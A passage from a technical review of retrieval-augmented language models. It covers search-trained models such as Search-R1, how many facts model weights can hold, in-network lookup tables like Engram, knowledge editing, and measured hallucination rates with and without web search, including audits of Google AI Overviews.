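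The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing for good reasoning or sensible queries. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original. The second term is a small penalty for drifting from the original, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. In the main version, a second network predicts the reward. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt earns more reward than predicted, and less likely if it earns less.

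The text of an attempt contains both the model's words and the retrieved passages, which it did not write. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the training signal, which raised average accuracy over seven sets of questions from 34.3% to 43.1%.

When asked where the singer behind a perfume was born, a model trained by reinforcement learning without search wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran one more search, for McComb, before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as the model verifying its own conclusion. This interpretation is generous, because the model had just written that it needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was in.

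The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters. HotpotQA and Bamboogle consist of questions that need several steps.

| Method | Google questions | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no training | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Instructions to search repeatedly (Search-o1) | 15.1% | 18.7% | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
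| One search, no training | 34.9% | 29.9% | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 43.2% | 43.1% |

Search-R1 beat one-shot retrieval by almost 13 points on average, and its advantage grew with model size, from about 5 points at 3 billion parameters to 20 at 14 billion. Telling a model to search repeatedly without training it to do so worked worse than a single search, so models of this size need training to use a search engine well.

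Repeated searching doesn't explain the whole gain. Reinforcement learning without search raised the average by more than 9 points, no doubt partly because the model learned to give short answers that match the reference word for word. The one-shot system had no such training. Jin and colleagues don't report results for a model trained in the same way but allowed only one search, which would be a fairer comparison. The result on Bamboogle is better evidence for repeated searching, because none of the training questions came from that set and Search-R1 scored more than twice as high as one-shot retrieval.

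### Better signals than a right answer

Search-R1 is still a common baseline, but later methods address its weaknesses. A reward for the final answer reveals little about which search helped, so *LOTAPO* (2026) estimates the contribution of each turn. *Search-R2* (2026) cuts off a failed attempt where it went wrong and has the model continue from there. Earlier systems let the model change only the query, while *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) lets it change how the retriever works for each question, including how many candidates the retriever considers.

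Training models to do long searches is difficult. The *AutoRefine* method has the model summarise the evidence after each search. When *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested *AutoRefine* with a limit of 32 searches, training went wrong and the model ended up making fewer than one search per question on average. The paper's own method, which trains a model to track what it has found and what is still missing, scored 0.429 on average, compared with 0.345 for the best rival.

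A reward for exact matches, like the standard tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, encourages guessing when the searches fail. It also does little to discourage extra claims in longer answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The model gives the right year, 1889, but adds that the tower has 2.5 million rivets, which its source does not mention.

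Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$R=\alpha\,R_{\text{task}}-\lambda H$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the answer matches the reference, and $H$ estimates the risk, from 0 to 1, that the answer is hallucinated. A small classifier, trained on pairs of true and false answers, computes $H$ from the activity of the model's attention heads. Compared with the best similar system, the method lowered the share of answers with unsupported claims by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. In these tests, however, every question came with a fixed set of passages, so the model could choose among them but could not search for more.

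## Which knowledge belongs in the weights, and which is better looked up?

A model's weights suit facts that come up often and rarely change, along with the background the model needs to understand a question. A retrieval index is usually better for facts that are obscure, recent or private, or that a reader will want to check. Limited space in the weights is only part of the reason. A large model can hold an enormous number of facts, but it reliably learns only those that appear many times in training.

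### How many facts fit in a model

A value picked at random from $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure how much knowledge a model can hold. They invented people, gave each one random attributes, turned these into short English biographies and trained small models on nothing else. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, so one person's attributes carry

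$$\log_2 67{,}200+\log_2 200+\log_2 300+\log_2 100+\log_2 263+\log_2 2\approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored. After enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or the attributes of 294 million such people. They estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, though their estimate relies on a rough guess about how much knowledge a page of text contains.

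To reach 2 bits per parameter, a model has to meet each fact about 1,000 times. Capacity falls quickly when facts are rarer and the training text is full of junk. The table applies their ratios to a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Bits per parameter | People it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| Each fact 100 times, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
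| Each fact 100 times, seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 7 million |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 | 74 million |

The marker can be as simple as the name of the website at the start of each passage. The model learns which sites are rich in facts and stores more from them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and measured how much better the trained model could compress them:

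$$\text{bits memorised}=H(x)-\big(-\log_2 \hat p(x)\big)$$

$H(x)$ is the information in the string $x$, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 options, carries 704 bits. If the model gives this string a probability of $2^{-204}$, the model has memorised 500 of those bits.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count any information about one exact string, including partly memorised strings. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that appeared in training in varied wordings and that the model can use to answer questions. In a third experiment, models trained to memorise random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026). Capacity per parameter is evidently not a single constant, and the 2-bit figure is more relevant for factual questions.

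Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model's capacity is tiny next to its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could keep one bit for every 520 tokens, so it has to discard almost everything particular to a given page and mostly keeps what many pages repeat.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in real training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the team found evidence that the link was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions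 with few relevant documents, and that retrieval reduced the dependence on those documents.

Mallen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Retrieval helped greatly with obscure subjects, but it sometimes made answers about famous ones worse, because the model could already answer correctly and the retrieved passage could mislead it. They therefore built a system that retrieves only when the subject is obscure enough, which improved results by up to 10% and cost less to run.

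Both studies used models that are now four years old. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) suggests that the problem remains but now affects more obscure facts. Li had for years asked new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from a single year.

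Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the hardest require the model to name a computer scientist's research field and one real paper, system or colleague. Models with 1.6 trillion parameters still can't do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points.

Newer models of the same size were hardly better. Small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests, and the same trend here would mean a gain of about 15 points a year. Li measured a gain of 1.6 points a year, with a margin of error that includes zero. This makes sense if a model can learn better ways to reason but cannot deduce the year a museum opened.

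Li's method somewhat exaggerates the effect of model size. Li sorted questions into tiers using six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but also evidence against the trend. The comparison over time is more interesting, and depends less obviously on this filter. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), likewise describes failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge that have persisted as models have grown.

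### Lookup tables inside the network

Some recent models have a memory that lies between ordinary weights and an index. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a standard model uses several layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. Their module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up such phrases instead.

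At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers in several large tables, and the program fetches those rows. Each row is a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so a gate decides how much of the result to use:

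$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=\alpha\,v$$

Here $h$ represents the context so far, $k$ and $v$ are two transformations of the fetched rows, and $d$ is the length of $h$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rows don't match the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero and they have almost no effect.

The team compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that divides much of the network into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. With total size and computation fixed, the best results came from moving 20–25% of the idle parameters from experts to tables. Moving too many made the model worse, because tables can't do the work of computation. In models with 27 billion parameters, the results were:

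| Test | Experts only | With Engram | With Engram, tables three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (includes obscure subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

The last column shows a larger model, with 40 billion parameters. Reasoning improved more than factual recall, probably because the early layers no longer had to reassemble familiar phrases.

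When the team switched off the tables in the finished model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. DeepSeek has since built Engram into a commercial model, V4.1-Flash. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in the tables. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that emptying those tables cut the model's accuracy on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6%, though its wrong answers were still well formed.

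At equal size, the model with Engram beat the one without by just 0.2 points on PopQA, so the 37-point figure overstates how much knowledge the tables add. Training seems to store many facts in the tables that would otherwise have gone into the experts, so removing the tables afterwards does far more damage than training without them.

Chen and colleagues also compressed the tables to about one bit per number. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the full model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, while the compressed one answered Ellen Gilchrist. The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the pieces of "Pianoplayers", so an error in a rare name's rows affects the output far more than an error in the rows for a common word. A developer who compresses a model to save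 memory may therefore see little change on common questions but get more invented answers about obscure ones.

Cheng and colleagues put Engram's table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, and lost less than 3% in speed. But the knowledge in Engram is still parametric. Unlike a retrieval index, it matches exact wording rather than meaning, and its rows are learned numbers with no source that a reader could inspect.

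### Facts that go out of date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For many subjects, the model's knowledge ends earlier than the stated cutoff. Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues traced this in *Dated Data* (2024) to how developers collect web text. New web crawls contain a lot of old material, and deduplication software misses near-copies, so several outdated versions of a page can remain alongside the latest one.

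Older facts have also had more time to accumulate in the training data. Suppose that 1,000 pages a month name the head of some organisation. One person holds the post for ten years, and a successor takes over five months before the cutoff. The training data then contain 120,000 pages naming the predecessor and 5,000 naming the successor, so 96% of the pages support the outdated answer. People also keep writing about events for years afterwards, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered.

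Staleness and rarity are separate problems, and tests often measure only one. Jackson and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience became answerable in 2025, the year of the test. The best models got only 39% right, so most of their failures must have been on facts that had been public for some time.

### Retraining, editing or changing the index

A developer can update a model by continuing its training on newer text. This can handle large amounts of new material, but it is slow and expensive, and each new fact has to appear often enough to outweigh the old one. Fine-tuning on a list of new facts is quicker but, as described earlier, may teach the model to guess.

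Knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Many editors work in two steps. Suppose that Alex has moved from Lab M to Lab N. The editor first finds an internal output $v^*$ that would make the model name Lab N when it processes Alex's name. It then looks for a small change $\Delta W$ to one layer's weights $W$ that produces this output:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,k\approx v^*$$

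where $k$ is the layer's input at the end of the name. The trouble is that the edit is tied to the wording that produced $k$. A paraphrase produces a slightly different input, and a question about the city where Alex works may never use the edited fact at all.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, compared several editors on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with lookup tables similar to Engram's. After 2,000 edits that replaced true facts with false ones, the results were:

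| Method | Success on the edited prompt | Success on paraphrases | Success on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit, which edits the experts | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit, which edits the tables | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning halved the model's success on facts that nobody meant to change. A developer who checked only the edited prompts would miss this and think that all three methods worked.

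EngramEdit avoids much of this damage by changing the rows for rare phrases more than those for common ones. Suppose that two rows are active at Alex's name and their changes, $u_1$ and $u_2$, should add up to 1. The method minimises

$$(u_1+u_2-1)^2+\lambda_1u_1^2+\lambda_2u_2^2$$

With a penalty $\lambda_1$ of 1 for a common phrase and $\lambda_2$ of 0.1 for a rare one, the best changes are 0.08 and 0.83, respectively. The rare phrase takes ten times as much of the edit, and since few other sentences use it, the edit affects little else. Before editing, the method also has the model rephrase each fact in several ways, so that the edit covers the rows other wordings would use. About 2% of paraphrases still reached none of the edited rows, and these accounted for half of the remaining paraphrase failures.

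Getting a model to apply the implications of an edited fact remains harder. On MQuAKE, a set of questions that each combine two to four facts, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival, probably because the model writes out the intermediate names as it reasons, and each name triggers its own lookup. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the method doesn't work on models without such lookup tables.

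Changing the index is much simpler. Lewis and colleagues updated their system's answers about office-holders by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another. An edit to the index does not automatically carry over to its implications either. To answer where Alex works, the system has to retrieve the page about Alex's new job and then the page about Lab N, and a single search may find only one of them. Still, anyone can see what the index contains, and a bad update is quick to undo.

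### Can a small model with an index match a large one?

RETRO, an early system from Borgeaud and colleagues that retrieves similar chunks of text as it writes, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters. In 2022, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues reported that their Atlas system, with 11 billion parameters, answered over 42% of a set of Google questions correctly after training on just 64 examples, 3 percentage points more than a model with 540 billion parameters.

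Such comparisons leave out the size of the index. RETRO relied on an enormous database, and part of its advantage came from copying passages that closely resembled the test text. Predicting text and answering trivia questions also favour retrieval. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao et al., 2024) reports that results kept improving as the index grew, with no clear limit, and that a small model with a large index could beat a larger model without one on tasks that depend on knowledge.

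The argument for small models is weaker when a question takes several searches. In the Search-R1 experiments, larger models gained much more than smaller ones from learning to search repeatedly. Retrieval can replace much of the knowledge a large model stores, but less of its skill. A small model can copy an answer from a passage that contains it, but it is worse at working out what to look for next.

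### Reading everything instead of searching

Some models now accept so much text that a developer can skip the retriever and put a whole collection of documents into the input. This avoids two common failures of retrieval, which are missing the right passage and returning a passage that makes no sense without the surrounding text. It works well for one long contract or a medium-sized program.

Long inputs take a lot of memory and computation because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, in the KV cache, and uses them to generate each new token. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* notes that both this memory and the computation per new token grow with the length of the input. Better designs have reduced both. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that the earlier V3.2 needed.

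Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash reads a million new tokens for 15 cents, or for 0.3 cents if it has recently processed the same text and kept the results, according to VentureBeat's report on its launch (Franzen, 2026). Five retrieved passages of 200 tokens each would cost 0.015 cents. The full million tokens therefore cost 1,000 times as much as the passages on the first reading, and 20 times as much on later readings that reuse the kept results.

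At these prices, someone who asks many questions about the same documents may reasonably prefer to load them all. But loading documents can't replace a large index. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, or roughly 6 billion tokens, which would fill the model's million-token input 6,000 times.

Lookup tables inside the network may help a model use long inputs. After training both 27-billion-parameter models on inputs of about 32,000 tokens, Cheng and colleagues asked them to find several facts planted in a long text. The model without Engram found 84.2% of the facts and the model with it found 97.0%, even when the team used an earlier version of the Engram model that was no better than the other model at predicting text in general. Cheng and colleagues think the tables take over recognizing familiar phrases, which leaves more attention for distant parts of the input.

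### Is stored knowledge still worth testing?

In July 2026 the AI researcher Florian Brand argued that only a model's performance with web search matters. Maksym Andriushchenko, another AI researcher, replied that searching for every statement costs too much.

Suppose an answer of 700 tokens contains 20 factual statements, and the model runs one search for each, reading 2,000 tokens of results every time. At the prices Franzen gives, writing the answer costs about 0.04 cents and reading the results costs 0.6 cents, some 14 times as much, before any fee for the searches themselves. That expense is negligible for one important answer but large for a service with a billion users, and running 20 searches in a row could keep each user waiting for many seconds.

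Money and delay are only part of the comparison:

| | Knowledge in the weights | Knowledge in an index |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a question | No extra input | The search, plus every passage the model reads |
| Delay | None added | One search, or several in sequence |
| Updating | More training, or edits with side effects | Replace a document |
| Checking a claim | No source to inspect | The system can show the passage |
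| Removing a record | Hard to do and hard to verify | Delete it from the index |
| Use in reasoning | Available at every step | Available once the model thinks to look |

Private records belong in an index. A hospital can limit each doctor's searches to that doctor's own patients, whereas a model trained on the records might reveal them to anyone who uses it. It is hard even to confirm that a record has been removed from a model's weights. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was part of it. But retrieval also creates a privacy risk when the system sends a user's question to an outside search engine.

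The last row of the table is the best argument against Brand's view. A person asks a chatbot for a meal plan and mentions a medicine. If the model has learned that the medicine reacts badly with grapefruit, it can leave grapefruit out or search for the details. If it hasn't, nothing in the request would prompt it to search. A test that allows web search would catch this failure only if its questions were as indirect as this request. Most factual questions name the thing to look up.

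Brand's position is much stronger for obscure details. Given Li's results, it makes little sense to enlarge a model tenfold so that it can recall more founding dates when a search would find them. For this kind of work, a small model that declines questions it can't answer reliably may be enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest pairing search tools with models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which recalled few facts but often declined to answer. They add that such a model still needs enough knowledge to search well, since it can't write a good query about an acronym it can't interpret.

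## How far does retrieval reduce errors in text?

The clearest way to test retrieval is to ask one model the same questions with and without a search tool. In such tests, search removes most of the errors on short factual questions and a smaller share in long answers that have to cite their sources. Audits of finished products, such as the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, are closer to everyday use and can show how many errors remain. But they almost never include a version without retrieval, so they usually can't show how many errors retrieval prevented.

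### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA is especially well suited to search, because its questions name the thing to look up and their answers don't change. Without web access, GPT-5-thinking answered 40% of the 4,326 questions wrongly. Fan and colleagues report that it answered 95.1% correctly with web search, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong.

Search also matters more here than using a newer model. GPT-4o Search Preview, a search version of an older OpenAI model, answers 90% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 without search answers only about half correctly.

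These scores leave little room for improvement. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty, so a perfect system would score around 97%. More than half of GPT-5-thinking's missing 4.9 points may therefore come from these faulty items, and a rival that scored 96% would not be clearly better. The questions and answers are also public, so a search could in principle turn up the answer key.

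### Long answers on familiar topics

The LongFact benchmark tests long answers and measures the share of claims that are wrong. A *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* gives OpenAI's results for LongFact questions about people, places and similar subjects. GPT-5's error rate was 1.4% without browsing and 0.8% with it. The error rate of its predecessor, o3, was 7.9% without browsing and 5.1% with it.

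Browsing removed about 43% of GPT-5's errors and 35% of o3's. The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-4o's error rate without browsing was 1.1%, and o3's rate with browsing was nearly five times as high. Fan and colleagues point out that LongFact's topics are extensively documented online, so the facts usually appear many times in a model's training data and there is little need to look them up.

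Error rates are much higher on the prompts that people send to ChatGPT. With browsing enabled, OpenAI found incorrect claims at a rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main and 12.9% for GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking also made more correct claims per response than GPT-4o (7.2 compared with 6.8), so its lower error rate did not come from saying less. Error rates therefore differ widely even among models with web access. The chart doesn't show how much that access reduced errors, because it has no figures with browsing off, and models with browsing enabled don't search for every prompt.

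### Facts that change

Search ought to help most with facts that are newer than the model. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu and colleagues (2023) test this with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four groups. Three groups cover facts that never change, change over several years, or change within a year, and the fourth has questions with a false premise. The team updates the answers as the world changes. Under FreshQA's strict grading, an answer fails if any part is outdated or made up, even if the main point is right.

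GPT-4, whose training data at the time ended in 2021, answered 28.6% of the questions correctly. The team then added search results to its input, ordered by date with the newest closest to the question, along with a few worked examples of how to use them. Accuracy rose to 75.6%, though the examples may account for some of the gain.

These figures are now out of date, and FreshQA results are hard to apply to other models anyway, because the gain from search depends on how long after a model's knowledge cutoff it is tested. A model has few outdated facts for search to correct a month after its cutoff, but many two years later. A percentage improvement from search on changing facts therefore means little without both dates.

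Google's later FACTS benchmark suite tests memory and search separately, but Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that it doesn't cover rapidly changing information. The two tests also use different questions, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers advises some suspicion of the benchmark because Google built it and Google's model leads it, though part of the question set is private and other companies can submit models.

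### Conversations that require citations

HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, is much harder to solve with a single search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic on trial for assault said, the night before the alleged crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A research question asks how survival analysis handles censored observations, cases in which the event of interest has not happened by the end of the study.

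The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half with between 5 and 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical guidelines were public before 2023. Most of this material could therefore have been in the models' training data, and search mainly helped the models recover details rather than find newer information.

Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions. Another language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and asking each follow-up as a natural next question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

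To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged 100 conversations in each of the three subjects that require citations, and took five random claims from each answer. With three answers per conversation, the full-text checker described earlier received at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. In coding, where models seldom cite anything, the judge read all 600 responses in full and flagged any that installed a package, imported a module or called a function that doesn't exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the data library pandas.

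Only two models, both from late 2025, have results both with and without search. Google's search tool returned links that the checker could not open, and the open models' interfaces did not include search.

| Share hallucinated | GPT-5.2-thinking | The same with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions (claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
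| Medical guidelines (claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding (responses) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Without search, the average was 11 points lower for GPT-5.2-thinking than for GPT-5-thinking (53.8% against 64.8%). Adding search to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered it by a further 15.6 points.

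The average is hard to interpret because it mixes shares of claims with shares of responses. On just the three subjects with citations, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 60.9% to 45.7%.

The rate went up with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding, but neither increase is good evidence that search did harm. The legal rate rose by 2.1 points, and with about 1,500 claims each with and without search, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. The coding rate rose by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Claims from the same conversation also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the real uncertainty larger. GPT-5.2's legal rate varied by more than 2.1 points when only its reasoning effort changed, from 28.8% at low to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

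Still, it is surprising that search had no measurable benefit in either law or coding. That result doesn't hold for every model. Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on legal questions by almost 12 points and halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on coding questions.

In the subjects that require citations, the hallucination rate was higher in later turns. The input for each answer includes the whole conversation, with the model's earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

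### What the models without search had to do

The comparison favours search partly because models without it had to cite from memory, which they do poorly. According to Human Progress, the AI researcher Akari Asai told *Nature* that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o.

HalluHard also counts a true statement as hallucinated if it cites a source that doesn't exist, so the 84% for Opus 4.5 without search is not the share of its statements that were false. Part of the fall to 29.6% with search comes from the search tool supplying titles and links that the model would otherwise have had to reconstruct.

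A fairer comparison would add a third condition, in which the model answers without search or citations and the checker looks for evidence anywhere on the web. The gap would almost certainly shrink, but HalluHard does not show by how much.

### Real references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues also report false references and unsupported content separately for the research questions. With search, Opus 4.5's rate of false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

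The two rates overlap, since a claim that cites a non-existent paper usually fails on content too. A short calculation separates them. Let $H$ be the share of claims that hallucinate in either way and $R$ the share with a false reference. Then $H-R$ is the share that cite a real work correctly but attribute to it something that it does not support. Among claims with a sound reference, the share with unsupported content is

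$$u=\frac{H-R}{1-R}$$

| Research questions | False reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | Unsupported, of claims with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement with search came from removing made-up references. With or without search, about 46 or 47 of every 100 claims cited a real paper that did not support them. This error is more troublesome for readers because they have to read the paper to catch it, whereas they can catch a made-up reference by searching for its title.

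Opus 4.5 improved on both counts, but its lead over GPT-5.2-thinking may have less to do with careful reading than it seems. Opus cited many more encyclopaedia pages, and claims taken from these are easier to support. GPT cited more research papers, whose details are often in PDF files that the models could not open.

The checker's roughly 12% disagreement with human annotators makes the exact rates uncertain, but it cannot explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

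### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from retrieved pages, and Google says more than 2 billion people see them. Google has also said that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might".

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how well the summaries match their sources. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected trending US searches and ran 55,393 of them in browser sessions with no history. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

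A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of every page its Overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Only vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., when the sources gave only the start and the usual length |
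| Sources disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024, when another source had 2023 |
| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when it only loops around it |
| No source mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

Together, the last three rows account for the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported, of which about 4.1 points involve a conflict with a source. An Overview contained 13 claims on average, and 58% of Overviews had at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, that figure would be about 78% ($1-0.89^{13}$), so they must be concentrated in some Overviews. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

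Several features of the method raise the 11.0% figure. The team did not collect pages from social and video sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied 14.2% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true rate probably lies between 5.3% and 11.0%. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the team fetched them.

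Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient. The splitting step missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews, so the rate describes only the claims that step extracted.

These figures measure whether the pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. An unsupported claim can still be true, and Coachella may well have sold its tickets on AXS. A claim that faithfully repeats a page's mistake counts as supported. Xu and colleagues did not run Gemini without retrieval, so their audit cannot show whether retrieval brought the rate of unsupported claims down to 11% from 15% or from 60%. They also did not measure how many unsupported statements a person would make when summarising the same pages.

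### The same product on health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians specified what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

A classifier called HallOumi checked the statements that carried a citation and found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. It was stricter than the human coders, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements while they accepted 67%. After correcting for this difference, the team estimates that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Factual statements without a citation made up 20.8% of everything in the Overviews.

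In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Unreadable pages add to the uncertainty. The team set aside 2,618 statements that cited at least one page that would not load and were not supported by the pages it could read. The classifier's uncorrected rate would be 56.5% if the missing pages supported all of these statements and 38.8% if they supported none.

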